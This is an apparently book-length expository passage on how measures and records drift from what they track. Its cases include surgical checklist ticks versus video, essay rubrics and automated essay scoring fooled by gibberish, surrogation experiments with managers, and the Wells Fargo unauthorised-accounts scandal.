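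After June 2010, reported use across the province never fell below 98%. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Nearly 800 patients died in the period before adoption, so a fall by half, as in the eight hospitals, would have been obvious, but a fall of up to a fifth remains possible. If the small drop was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

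### What teams recorded and what they did

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with video and sound recordings of the same 45 gynaecological operations at a hospital in Copenhagen. A nurse there ticks the 28 items of a local version of the checklist on a computer screen, and the hospital had relied on those ticks to know how its staff used the checklist. The nurses had recorded 89% of the items as done, but the teams had completed 47% according to the video.

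| Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right pause |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (time-out) | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's review of critical events | 91% | 69% |
| Anaesthetist's review of critical events | 89% | 22% |
| Need for antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |

The gap overstates how many tasks staff neglected, because the researchers gave credit for an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right pause. Staff checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthetic machine but rarely announced it. They counted the instruments aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. Nurses who ticked those boxes were right that the task had been done. This doesn't explain the ticks for introductions, which consist of saying people's names aloud. Three teams made introductions, but nurses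 ticked the box for 43.

The pattern of ticks also suggests that nurses often ticked items as a block. In 31 of the 45 operations, they ticked the same twelve of the fifteen sign-in items. In the other 14, they left most of the anaesthetic items blank. Those 14 records would lower the hospital's score, but they are probably more accurate. Nurses also failed to tick some checks that had been done. Every team verified the patient's identity at the sign-in, but nurses ticked that item only 39 times.

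Researchers elsewhere have found similar gaps. For *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017) sent trained observers into eleven hospitals, where teams completed 27% of the checklist on average while the medical records showed 86%. In *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026) studied 212 operations on blood vessels at a Belgian centre. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but video showed that they completed 46.8%. The company that makes the video recorder has an interest in showing that paper records mislead, and Møller and colleagues reviewed their recordings on its premises. But Giles and colleagues used observers in the room and found the widest gap of the three studies.

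Surgical teams can complete more than half of a checklist. In *The OR Black Box*, Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) scored teams' completion of items at 67% across 3,879 operations at another large centre with the same recorder.

Use of the checklist can decline quickly. About two years after the original trial, Vogts and colleagues had a medical student watch 100 operations at Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight trial hospitals. Teams carried out the sign-in in 99 and the time-out in 94, but the sign-out in only 2. Even when a nurse read an item aloud, the others did not always take it in. Nurses nearly always stated the patient's allergies, but anaesthetic staff acknowledged this in only 23% of cases, and surgeons, when they were present, never did.

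### Making surgery auditable

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how such records come about. Outside inspectors can seldom watch the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. To pass, the organisation has to make itself auditable by producing records they can inspect. Power saw two dangers. Staff may produce the records for the inspectors and go on working as before, which he called decoupling, or the demands of the audit may take over the work, which he called colonisation.

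Ontario's hospitals had good reason to make their checklist use auditable, because the ministry published each hospital's compliance percentage and, from 2011, Canada's accreditation body required hospitals to use the checklist. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether each operation counted. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Several said that staff marked the checklist as complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon said that "nurses are biased to mark it complete", because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another surgeon said that doing some part of the checklist counted as completing it. These are the views of the few who agreed to talk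 (22 of the 607 doctors approached), but they are consistent with the camera recordings from Copenhagen.

In *The Audit Society*'s terms, this is decoupling, but there were also signs of colonisation. A surgeon complained that documentation had grown dramatically and taken time away from patients. A hospital can have both problems at once if paperwork increases but conversation does not.

A nurse who ticks "team introduced" after a silent time-out knows the record is false, as do shop staff who hide unhappy customers from surveyors. The reification happens when a manager or a ministry takes the compliance percentage as a description of what teams do. The tick protects the nurse and the percentage protects the hospital, which fits Porter's point that numbers protect officials. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the Belgian study, points out that in an ordinary audit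 the person who reports compliance belongs to the team that performs the checklist and may be under pressure to report high compliance.

A percentage can mislead even when everyone reports honestly. In Copenhagen, both the records and the videos showed that every team held a sign-in and a time-out. A hospital that counted only whether those pauses took place could truthfully report 100%, even though its teams covered fewer than half of the checklist items. Ontario calculated its figure this way, from a yes or no for each operation.

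### Why Ontario saw so little improvement

Supporters of the checklist objected strongly to the Ontario study. In a reply that Longwoods published, doctors who had led the Toronto part of the original trial worried that the study's publication would do patients a disservice. Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, wrote the editorial that accompanied the study. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that he doubted the hospitals' figures.

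Ontario's patients were at low risk to begin with, since about 61% of the operations were day cases and a fifth were on eyes. That may explain why the absolute fall in deaths was small, but it explains the small proportional fall less well. Among Ontario's emergency patients, the death rate fell from 4.5% before the checklist to 4.1% afterwards, again a statistically insignificant fall of about a tenth. The original trial's evidence for hospitals in rich countries was also weaker than its headline result suggests. In the four it included, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

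Critics also thought that three months was too short, and changing how a surgical team talks may well take longer. But Haynes and colleagues found a large effect in data they began collecting in the first week of use, whereas Urbach and colleagues waited three months after adoption. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods, with similar results.

Poor implementation is the most plausible of the three, though critics disagree about what went wrong. According to Møller and colleagues, some complained that most hospitals used a standard checklist without adapting it and that staff had no formal training. Urbach and colleagues report that 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special intervention or educational programme, but the province required no team training. But the clinicians whom Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed across Canada said hospitals had altered the checklist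 so much to suit existing habits that the team sometimes no longer met at the important moments.

At a hospital in the Netherlands, teams fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations, and the odds of death for those patients were 0.23 times what they had been before the checklist was introduced. Compared with the same baseline, the odds were 1.16 times as high for patients whose teams completed part of the checklist and 1.57 times as high for those whose teams completed none of it. Selection, rather than proper use of the checklist, probably explains much of the difference, as Urbach and colleagues argue when they cite these figures. When a patient arrives bleeding to death, the team may skip the checklist, and the patient is more likely to die whether they skip it or not.

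A rough calculation shows why the records matter so much here. Suppose a properly performed checklist prevents 47% of deaths, as the eight-hospital figures imply, and a badly performed one prevents none. Ontario's 9% fall is then what one would expect if teams performed it properly in about a fifth of operations:

0.09 ÷ 0.47 = 0.19

But deaths would also fall by about 9% if nearly every team performed the checklist properly and it prevented only about 9% of deaths. Teams would need better training in the first case, whereas in the second we should expect less from the checklist. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often Ontario's teams really carried out the checklist, which the province's only figure, 98%, did not show.

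### Checking the check

Urbach and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported one the following year from two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments began using the checklist in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though it comes from only two hospitals, whose staff knew when they had started using the checklist. Møller and colleagues also cite a 2024 video study that linked better performance of the checklist with better patient outcomes. That link has the same weakness as the Dutch figures, because a routine operation leaves more time for a careful checklist.

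So it was reasonable to stop relying on memory for these steps. The checklist took little judgement away from anyone, since the surgeon still decides which steps are critical and the anaesthetist still decides what to worry about. The mistake was to use ticks to judge whether teams were having the conversation.

Some hospitals have improved use of the checklist by working on how teams talk through it. ECRI (2014), which studies patient safety, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. Staff helped adapt the checklist, and the hospital clarified what each item meant and how teams should carry it out. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen, 2021) reports that use in Adelaide rose from 3.5% to 63% over five rounds of changes. It warns that hospitals auditing only their paper records may not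 know they have a problem.

Observers can also judge qualities that a ticked box doesn't record. Rennie and colleagues used a form on which raters grade a team from 1 to 7 on adherence, communication, attitude and engagement, much as examiners rate students. Teams scored lowest on engagement. However, a team that knows which behaviour the raters reward could learn to display it when it is being filmed.

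Observation takes more time than counting ticked boxes, but a hospital does not need to watch every operation. Møller and colleagues estimated average completion at between 43% and 50% from 45 operations. A department would learn more about its use of the checklist by watching a few dozen randomly chosen operations a year than by collecting thousands of completed forms.

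## Marking writing: from readers who disagreed to rubrics and machines

An essay's mark depends on a reader's judgement, and readers disagree. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) measured how much they disagree and looked for the reasons. They collected 300 papers by American college freshmen of widely varying ability and had 53 readers grade them on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers gave them no common criteria because they wanted to see how educated people grade when nobody controls them.

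Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. That spread partly reflects the size of the panel, since one eccentric reader among the 53 can add a grade. The median correlation between readers, which doesn't depend on the size of the panel, was only 0.31. By the usual formula for pooling raters, the average of two such readers would have a reliability of 0.47, and it would take about twenty readers to reach 0.90.

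More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest included substantial agreement on general merit, along with systematic differences among readers. Diederich and his colleagues looked for these differences using factor analysis, which Spearman's successors had applied to intelligence tests, but they applied it to the readers. They found five "schools of thought", each made up of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. Profession does not seem to explain the schools, because readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

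### From schools of thought to a scoring guide

Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and "flavor". In 1966 Diederich drew on them for a scale with eight criteria, each worth up to five points before weighting. Researchers used the scale for more than two decades. Its categories have close counterparts in later guides, such as the Northwest Regional Educational Laboratory's *6+1 Trait® Writing Scoring Continuum*, which covers ideas, organisation, voice, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions and presentation.

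In 1961 the factors described differences between readers. A lawyer who cared most about ideas and an editor who cared most about wording could grade the same paper differently without either necessarily being wrong. The scale instead treated the factors as qualities that every essay has in some amount, and its weights set in advance how much each group of readers' preferences would count.

Critics such as Bob Broad have accused Diederich of setting out to simplify and standardise the evaluation of writing. Haswell once made a similar criticism but now thinks it unfair. Diederich wanted the scale to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, and he despised school marks. In Haswell's view, people who later used the scale to pass or fail students went against Diederich's purpose.

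With a rubric like Diederich's, the designers choose the criteria and describe each level of quality for each one. The marker decides which description best fits the essay on each criterion and records the number. Someone then multiplies the numbers by their weights and adds them up, so if ideas count double, a 4 for ideas adds 8 to the total. ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics* calls this analytic scoring and contrasts it with holistic scoring, an overall judgement made with the criteria in mind. A holistic marker can decide that a brilliant argument makes up for poor spelling in one essay but not in another, whereas an analytic rubric applies the same weights to every essay. AI developers now use weighted rubrics in much the same way to train language models.

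### More agreement, uncertain validity

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, written for the task, and used with sample answers or marker training. They also concluded that a rubric alone does not make judgements valid. Reddy and Andrade's *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010) likewise found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and called for more attention to validity.

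Rubrics don't always improve agreement, and markers can agree for bad reasons. In an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn, people marked a sample of writing once with a rubric and once without. Mechanical features of the writing influenced them more than its content did, even when they used the rubric.

That experiment appears in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014), which also describes a much larger case. Every year about 200 trained markers in Western Australia scored stories by some 87,000 schoolchildren on nine criteria, including spelling, vocabulary, subject matter and an "on-balance judgement" of the whole. Totals could range from 0 to 60, but they clustered around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a child who gets 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55% of the children had the same score on at least seven of the nine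 criteria. The same children's results in reading and mathematics showed no such clusters.

The obvious explanation was a halo effect, in which a marker forms a general impression and repeats it under every heading. To test this, the researchers gave each marker a single criterion, so that nine people scored each story without seeing one another's marks, but the pattern remained. They then noticed that some of the descriptions overlapped. A story with "a beginning and a complication" earned a 2 for form, but it would almost inevitably also contain "two or more connected ideas", which earned a 2 for organisation. Rewording the descriptions helped only a little.

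The researchers concluded that the main cause was the use of the same number of levels for most criteria. The designers had chosen that number for tidiness, and it did not match the differences markers could see. A new team compared about a hundred stories and described only the differences they found, which gave seven levels for vocabulary but three for paragraphing. The peaks disappeared with the new rubric and did not return during the three years the researchers followed.

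The statistic for internal reliability was about 0.96 for the old rubric and 0.94 for the new one. An official who chose by this statistic alone would have kept the worse rubric, because markers who repeat the same number nine times produce very consistent scores. A smooth spread of totals does not prove that the new distinctions are correct either. A separate study provides better evidence: scores on the new rubric correlated at 0.92 with those from a quite different method, comparing stories in pairs. But that study covered only the new rubric, so it can't show how much the redesign improved the marking.

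### Sadler's objection

Royce Sadler, an Australian specialist in assessment, argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that no list of criteria fixed in advance, however well designed, can settle how good a piece of work is. Markers regularly meet work that is better or worse as a whole than its scores on the separate criteria imply. The criteria overlap, so a marker may reward or punish the same feature twice. Some qualities become relevant only when a particular piece of work displays them.

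Suppose a teacher asks for an essay on whether the town should close its library, and marks it on four criteria. An essay needs an introduction and clear transitions to score well for organisation.

| Criterion (0 to 5) | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Organisation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Style | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mechanics | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Essay A is orderly, correct and forgettable. Essay B jumps without warning between an old borrower's memories, and the last paragraph reveals why each one mattered. Essay C also has good material and good sentences, but its jumps serve no purpose and the reader gets lost. The teacher thinks B is the best and C the worst, but A scores highest on the rubric, and B and C tie.

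The teacher could quietly raise B's mark for organisation to 4. That would put B first, but the record would show an introduction and transitions that B doesn't have. Changing the weights can't separate B from C, because they have identical scores on every criterion. If ideas and style count double, for example, A gets 24 and B and C both get 25.

A defender of rubrics could fairly reply that the criterion for organisation was badly written. If it asked whether the order suits the essay's purpose, B might get 5 and C only 1, and the totals would be 18 for B, 16 for A and 14 for C, as the teacher wanted. The new criterion, however, again requires markers to judge the essay as a whole. They can easily agree on whether an essay has an introduction, but they may disagree about whether its order suits its purpose as much as they do about its quality.

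Designers cannot solve the problem by adding criteria either. Much of Essay B's force may come from the borrower never mentioning the closure. Nobody would put "leaves the main point unsaid" on a list of criteria for persuasive essays, because it would be a fault in most of them. A list that covered every such possibility would be too long to use.

Sadler's argument shows that a total can depart from a sound judgement of the whole, but not that any particular marker's judgement is sound. The teacher may just like stories about old people, and Diederich's readers were presumably just as confident in the grades on which they disagreed. As in clinical examinations, usually no later event shows whether the judgement was sound. So a school with one marker per essay must choose between a rubric that misses some good work and a reader whose preferences may decide the result.

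### Writing to the criteria

Published criteria also influence how students work. In *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress*, Torrance, Colley and colleagues (2005) studied education and training after the age of 16 in England and Wales, from academic courses to motor vehicle engineering. They interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them. Tutors coached students on the criteria, commented on successive drafts, helped them pick out evidence for their portfolios and asked leading questions while observing them at work. Torrance and colleagues accepted that clearer criteria made students more likely to succeed, but asked "succeed at what?" and feared that "criteria compliance" was coming to replace learning.

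These students did what their tutors told them good work required. They were not cheating, and neither were the medical students who asked more closed questions because they expected a checklist. The interviews and observations show that the tutors' coaching was common, but not that the same students would have learned more under vaguer criteria. According to the study, clear criteria also kept more people in education and helped more of them to qualify, and some of those people might otherwise have learned nothing further.

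Defenders of explicit criteria also argue that they are fairer. A student whose parents went to university may already know that "discuss" means to argue a case, or may feel free to ask. A student without that background may not know there is anything to ask. A department that doesn't state its criteria therefore gives an advantage to students who already know how academics think. This is a strong reason to explain what markers value, but it doesn't require anyone to compute the mark by adding up items. Some work, including Jonsson and Svingby's review, suggests that students gain little from a rubric if they receive little or no training in using it. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, observe that both the evidence for rubrics and the criticism of them have been growing.

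### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page, who directed Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut from 1964, wanted a computer to mark essays. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he coined the words "trin" and "prox". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt choice of words. A prox is something a computer can count that approximates or correlates with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

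Page's team took 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, and at least four teachers judged the overall quality of each. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. The computer counted thirty proxes in each essay, and the team used a standard statistical procedure to find the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements. Average word length correlated with those judgements at 0.51, the number of commas at 0.34, essay length at 0.32 and the number of common words at −0.48. Together the thirty proxes correlated with the judgements at 0.71.

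Page then set weights using half of a set of essays and applied them to mark the other 138. He printed the correlations between the marks given by four teachers and the computer, and challenged readers to identify the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's did not stand out.

Sceptics had told Page that a computer might grade mechanics but never creativity. He had eight English teachers rate each of 256 essays on five traits, adapted partly from Diederich's, and the same thirty proxes predicted the ratings for creativity (0.71) slightly better than those for mechanics (0.69). The teachers' pooled creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.72, which implies that two individual teachers' ratings would have correlated at only about 0.24. The proxes' correlation with creativity ratings could arise because creative pupils also use long words or because teachers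 mistake long words for creativity.

Page claimed that his newest program did better than an individual expert teacher, which is plausible if "better" means closer to the average of several teachers. A formula applies the same weights to every essay and is unaffected by fatigue. This consistency also helps explain why formulas matched or beat clinicians at prediction. Page still kept his proxes distinct from his trins. He described the program as a simulation of teachers' ratings, with little concern for how teachers arrived at them. He also admitted that it largely ignored word order, so shuffling the words within each sentence would have left nearly all thirty counts unchanged.

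### Nonsense that scored well

Proxes work because pupils who write well also tend to write more and use a larger vocabulary, but this link holds only while people write as they ordinarily would. By 1995 Page was testing his software on essays from a teacher-licensing examination. Education Week (1995) noted that human markers tended to give longer essays higher scores.

Les Perelman, a retired professor at MIT, set out to show that grading machines can give high scores to meaningless essays. His BABEL Generator (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator) produces grammatical gibberish in less than two seconds. Engadget (2014) quotes an example: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." One generated essay scored 5.4 out of 6, which put it in the 90th percentile. Perelman told Education Week (2014) that a machine that scores incoherent nonsense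 highly cannot be grading human communication.

The conclusion is right about what the machine measures, but it doesn't refute the finding that machine scores agree fairly well with human ones on essays written in good faith. Borsboom and his colleagues defend a causal view of validity, under which the nonsense essay is strong evidence against the scores' validity, because its score rose without any good writing to cause it. On Kane's view, the scores might still be usable where candidates write in good faith, but candidates in an examination have a reason not to.

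The Educational Testing Service (ETS), whose program e-rater was among those fooled, worked on detecting such essays. Its researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor reported in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) that a scoring system could flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of honest ones. They acknowledged that this was only one kind of gaming. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they had solved a problem that did not exist, since he had built the generator as a research tool. Perelman's argument is the stronger one, because candidates can't run BABEL in the examination hall but can memorise long words and impressive stock phrases. A detector trained on complete gibberish may not flag a sensible essay padded with them.

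Large examinations in 2025 and 2026 generally combine machines with human markers. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* notes that e-rater supplies one of the two scores for an essay in the Graduate Record Examination, a common entrance test for American graduate schools. A trained reader gives the other score, and a second reader steps in if the two differ too much. Texas relies more heavily on the machine. Since December 2023, its education agency has had a computer score most written answers in state tests and has sent about a quarter to people, including answers the program could not score with confidence. The Graduate Record Examination's system should catch an essay like Perelman's if the reader pays attention. The Texas system protects less well against padding, because a padded essay may resemble good essays closely enough for the program to score it with confidence.

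### Judging in pairs

Comparative judgement is another way to make marks more reliable, without splitting the judgement into parts. A judge reads two essays and decides only which is better, without giving marks or following a list of items. Other judges compare other pairs, and a computer works out a scale from all the decisions. The idea goes back to Thurstone, who published a law of comparative judgement in 1927.

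In the simplest version, the scale comes from the odds that judges will prefer one essay to another. If they choose A over B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1. If they also choose B over C by 3 to 1, the model expects them to choose A over C by

3 × 3 = 9 to 1

or 90% of the time. The computer looks for the set of values that best fits all the decisions, so it can place two essays on the same scale even if nobody has compared them directly.

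Comparison completely removes the disagreement that arises because some markers are more severe than others. A severe marker might give two essays 4 and 6 where a lenient one gives them 7 and 9, but both would choose the second essay. Comparison also spreads each essay's result over several judges, though a school could get that benefit by averaging ordinary grades from as many readers. The study that produced the correlation of 0.92 used twenty judges, who each compared about a hundred pairs of scripts. Humphry and Heldsinger present the result as support for their rubric, but it is equally good evidence that judges without a rubric can produce a consistent scale.

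Comparative judgement also answers much of Sadler's objection. Judges can prefer essay B to essay A, and A to essay C, without deciding whether B's missing introduction is a fault. They still have to agree reasonably well about what makes writing good. If they belong to different schools of thought, the scale will reflect a compromise between them, and if they all overvalue long words, the scale will be reliable but will overrate essays that use them.

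The method is also laborious for a large examination. If each of Western Australia's 87,000 stories were compared ten times, judges would have to make 435,000 decisions and read two stories for each. And it gives pupils no reasons for their ranking. A pupil ranked below a classmate can learn only that the judges tended to prefer the classmate's essay, so her teacher would still have to read hers and tell her what to improve.

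## Managers and performance scores: experiments on surrogation, and Wells Fargo

An outsider can seldom tell whether a school trusts its rubric totals because it has forgotten what they stand for or because it has no better way to mark 87,000 stories. Accounting researchers have tried to answer the same question about managers by experiment. They give people a goal and an imperfect measure of it, make the two conflict, and see which one people follow when they have nothing to gain from following the measure.

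Their vocabulary comes from the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri, who in 1975 used "surrogate" for anything that conveys information about the state of something else. A profit figure is a surrogate for the condition of a business. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) quotes Ijiri's view that such figures have "no utility in themselves" apart from what they represent. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) gave the name surrogation to managers' tendency to "act as though the measures were the construct of interest".

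### Taking the bonus away

A manager can act as though the measure were the construct without believing it. Suppose a firm's strategy is to satisfy its customers, and it tracks satisfaction with a survey. A manager has money for one of two projects. Faster repairs would please customers a good deal but raise the survey score by only 0.1, because few of those surveyed have needed a repair. Small gifts to people about to receive the survey would raise the score by 0.4 but please hardly anyone for long. A manager who chooses the gifts favours the measure over the strategy, but if the manager's bonus depends on the score, the choice may show only that the manager wants the bonus.

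If the researchers stop paying for the score, a manager who wanted only the money should switch to the repairs, but one who believes the score is satisfaction will keep choosing the gifts. Choi and colleagues found that people continued to favour the measure after the incentive was removed, and even when doing so cost them money. In two experiments, they also found that surrogation was most common among people whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less common among those whose pay depended on several. This makes sense, since someone who sees three conflicting satisfaction figures can hardly believe that each one is satisfaction itself.

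### Bets on a chessboard

Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, used chess because it has both a crude measure and a good one. The crude measure, material count, compares the pieces each side has left and ignores where they stand. The good one is a chess program's score, which also accounts for position. *Let Me Explain!*, an article Bentley co-wrote for Strategic Finance, describes two of the games. The program rated one side's advantage almost identically in both, at 4.34 and 4.36, so experienced players should bet about the same on each, even though the material count was 4 in one game and 0 in the other.

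Bentley's experienced players took the role of employee or boss. In each of three rounds, the employees studied ten boards with their material counts, bet on which side would win, and wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. They bet for themselves in the first and third rounds and for a boss in the second. The boss split a bonus among four employees after seeing their bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the program's scores or the results. Some employees knew the boss would also read their explanations, and the others knew the boss would not.

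Bentley measured bias as the average bet on games with an advantage in material minus the average bet on games with an advantage in position. These invented figures show how the calculation works:

| Round | Average bet, material advantage | Average bet, positional advantage | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| For themselves | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| For the boss | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| For themselves again | 70 | 50 | 20 |

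The rise from 5 to 35 would show employees distorting their decisions for the boss. They need not be making a mistake, since a large bet on a side with no extra pieces looks foolish to a boss who sees only the material count. In the last round, however, the biased bets only lose money, so the 15 points of bias above the starting level would indicate surrogation.

Players whose explanations the boss never saw showed surrogation. Their bias rose when they worked for the boss and did not return to its former level afterwards. Players whose explanations the boss read bet much as they had before and showed no surrogation. The boss could not check what they wrote, so the chance to explain seems to have been enough to prevent surrogation.

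Greed cannot explain the biased bets in the last round, but habit might. After ten games of attending to material, a player may keep doing so for a while without having changed any opinion about chess. *Let Me Explain!* concludes that the bias is very hard to remove once incentives have been in place, but ten further bets are not enough evidence for that.

### A water plant in Sparky City

Akinyele's experiment shows the problem with leaving out the last step. Eighty people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks each played the general manager of a fictional city's water treatment plant. After reading that poorer water could seriously affect the very old, the very young and the sick, they chose among nine ways to cut costs, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range. Half would receive a fixed sum worth $5, and the others would receive 20% of what they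 saved the plant.

Akinyele took the choice of a higher option on the list of nine as a sign of more surrogation. Participants on fixed pay chose option 4.56 on average and those on the bonus chose 6.98, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But participants on the bonus earned more by saving more, and Akinyele did not test what they chose once the bonus was removed. They could have understood that savings were not the same as good management and still chosen the money, particularly as nobody would drink the water. Akinyele allows that managers may surrogate "consciously" because they have no reason to look beyond the measure, but under the original definition that is gaming rather than surrogation.

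Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and wanted savings regardless of warnings, and the other half that it was flexible and would consider warnings. The averages were 6.03 and 5.58 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants remembered which kind of council they had, so they had evidently read the description, but reading a paragraph about a council is a weak substitute for working under one for years. With forty people in each group, the study could also have missed an effect as large as a whole step on the list.

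Most of this research shares the weaknesses of small samples, usually imaginary firms, and participants standing in for managers. It is not obvious which way this biases the results. Participants cannot walk round the shop or take a call from an angry customer, so they lack evidence that might correct a real manager's judgement. They also don't face the daily rankings and fear of dismissal that might make a real manager's judgement worse. Bentley's study is more persuasive because the players had a skill of their own and could see on their boards what the measure left out.

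### An easier question, or an excuse

Choi and colleagues explain surrogation as a case of attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. "What was the survey score?" is easier to answer than "Are our customers satisfied?", and the firm has already said that the two are connected. The score replaces the harder judgement unless the manager notices the substitution and rejects it.

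If this is right, managers should surrogate even when their pay isn't tied to the measure. *Surrogation fundamentals* (Black, Meservy and colleagues, 2022) found that giving them a measure was enough. A summary of an early version, *Surrogation*, also reports support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the strategy in mind. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (2024), a later brain-scanning study by the same group, looked at regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones. It reports more activity there for phrases naming measures than for phrases naming strategies. Whitehead would have recognised the contrast, but a difference in how people process two kinds of phrase doesn't show that they confuse what the phrases refer to.

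The rival explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. An employee who has bet on material to please a boss can relieve the discomfort by deciding that material really does win games. On this account, the distorted decision leads to the belief. Letting employees explain their decisions should therefore reduce surrogation, because an employee who can justify an unusual bet has no need to make one they don't believe in. Bentley found that distorted decisions accounted for part of the effect of pay on surrogation, and that the chance to explain had a larger effect on people who strongly prefer to be consistent.

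Neither dissonance nor substitution accounts for all the results. Black and colleagues' participants surrogated even without a bonus pushing them to act against their beliefs, which is hard to explain by dissonance. Bentley's employees all saw the same material counts and wrote explanations, but only those whose boss did not read the explanations surrogated, which is hard to explain by substitution alone. Probably, having a measure makes it tempting to answer an easy question in place of the hard one, and acting on the measure under pressure then gives people a reason to defend the confusion.

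The remedies researchers have tested fit this reading. In a further experiment, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers surrogated less if they had helped select the strategy, but not if they had only taken part in discussions about it (*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*). Someone who has chosen a strategy presumably has reasons for it that no score captures. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that a flexible measurement system also reduced surrogation in new-product decisions when the business environment was changing quickly and a wrong investment meant giving up a better one.

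### Eight accounts for the price of a relationship

Michael Harris and Bill Tayler use "delighting the customer" to illustrate surrogation in satisfaction surveys, but their chief example is the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, which it tracked by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. A customer who trusts a bank may well take out a mortgage and open a savings account there, so the number of products was a reasonable proxy. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* likewise attributes the bank's 3.5 million unauthorised accounts to surrogation.

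The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave smaller figures when it first penalised the bank. According to its *Consent Order* (2016), between May 2011 and July 2015 employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales practices since 2011. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and paid $185 million in penalties to three authorities.

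Plain fraud explains much of what happened in the branches, and the employees who committed it knew that an account is not the same as a customer relationship. The bank gave credit for a new account only if somebody put money in it, so employees moved money from a customer's real account into the unauthorised one, a practice called simulated funding. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned, describes a branch manager whose five relatives held 81 accounts, 24 of them in a teenage daughter's name. Another manager had staff falsify customers' telephone numbers so that the bank could not survey them.

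Employees were also frightened. Managers ranked districts daily, some telephoned branches several times a day, and senior staff called the sales goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Lawyers for the directors read 1,341 records of investigations and found that employees often blamed pressure to sell and rarely mentioned bonuses. Employees facing dismissal have reason to blame their bosses, and the lawyers did not choose the records at random. But a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day in early 2012 could earn only $250 a quarter from them, so fear of losing their jobs seems to have been the stronger motive. CFPB director Richard Cordray put more weight on money, saying that employees acted "to hit sales targets and receive bonuses".

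The argument for surrogation has to be based on the managers, who had less need to lie to themselves about any one account. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, warned in a 2004 email that if a bank looks at one metric alone, "you are asking for low value, unfunded bad cross sell". The directors also found that her team tolerated poor accounts as a necessary by-product of selling good ones. That was a bad calculation, but the people making it could still tell good accounts from poor ones.

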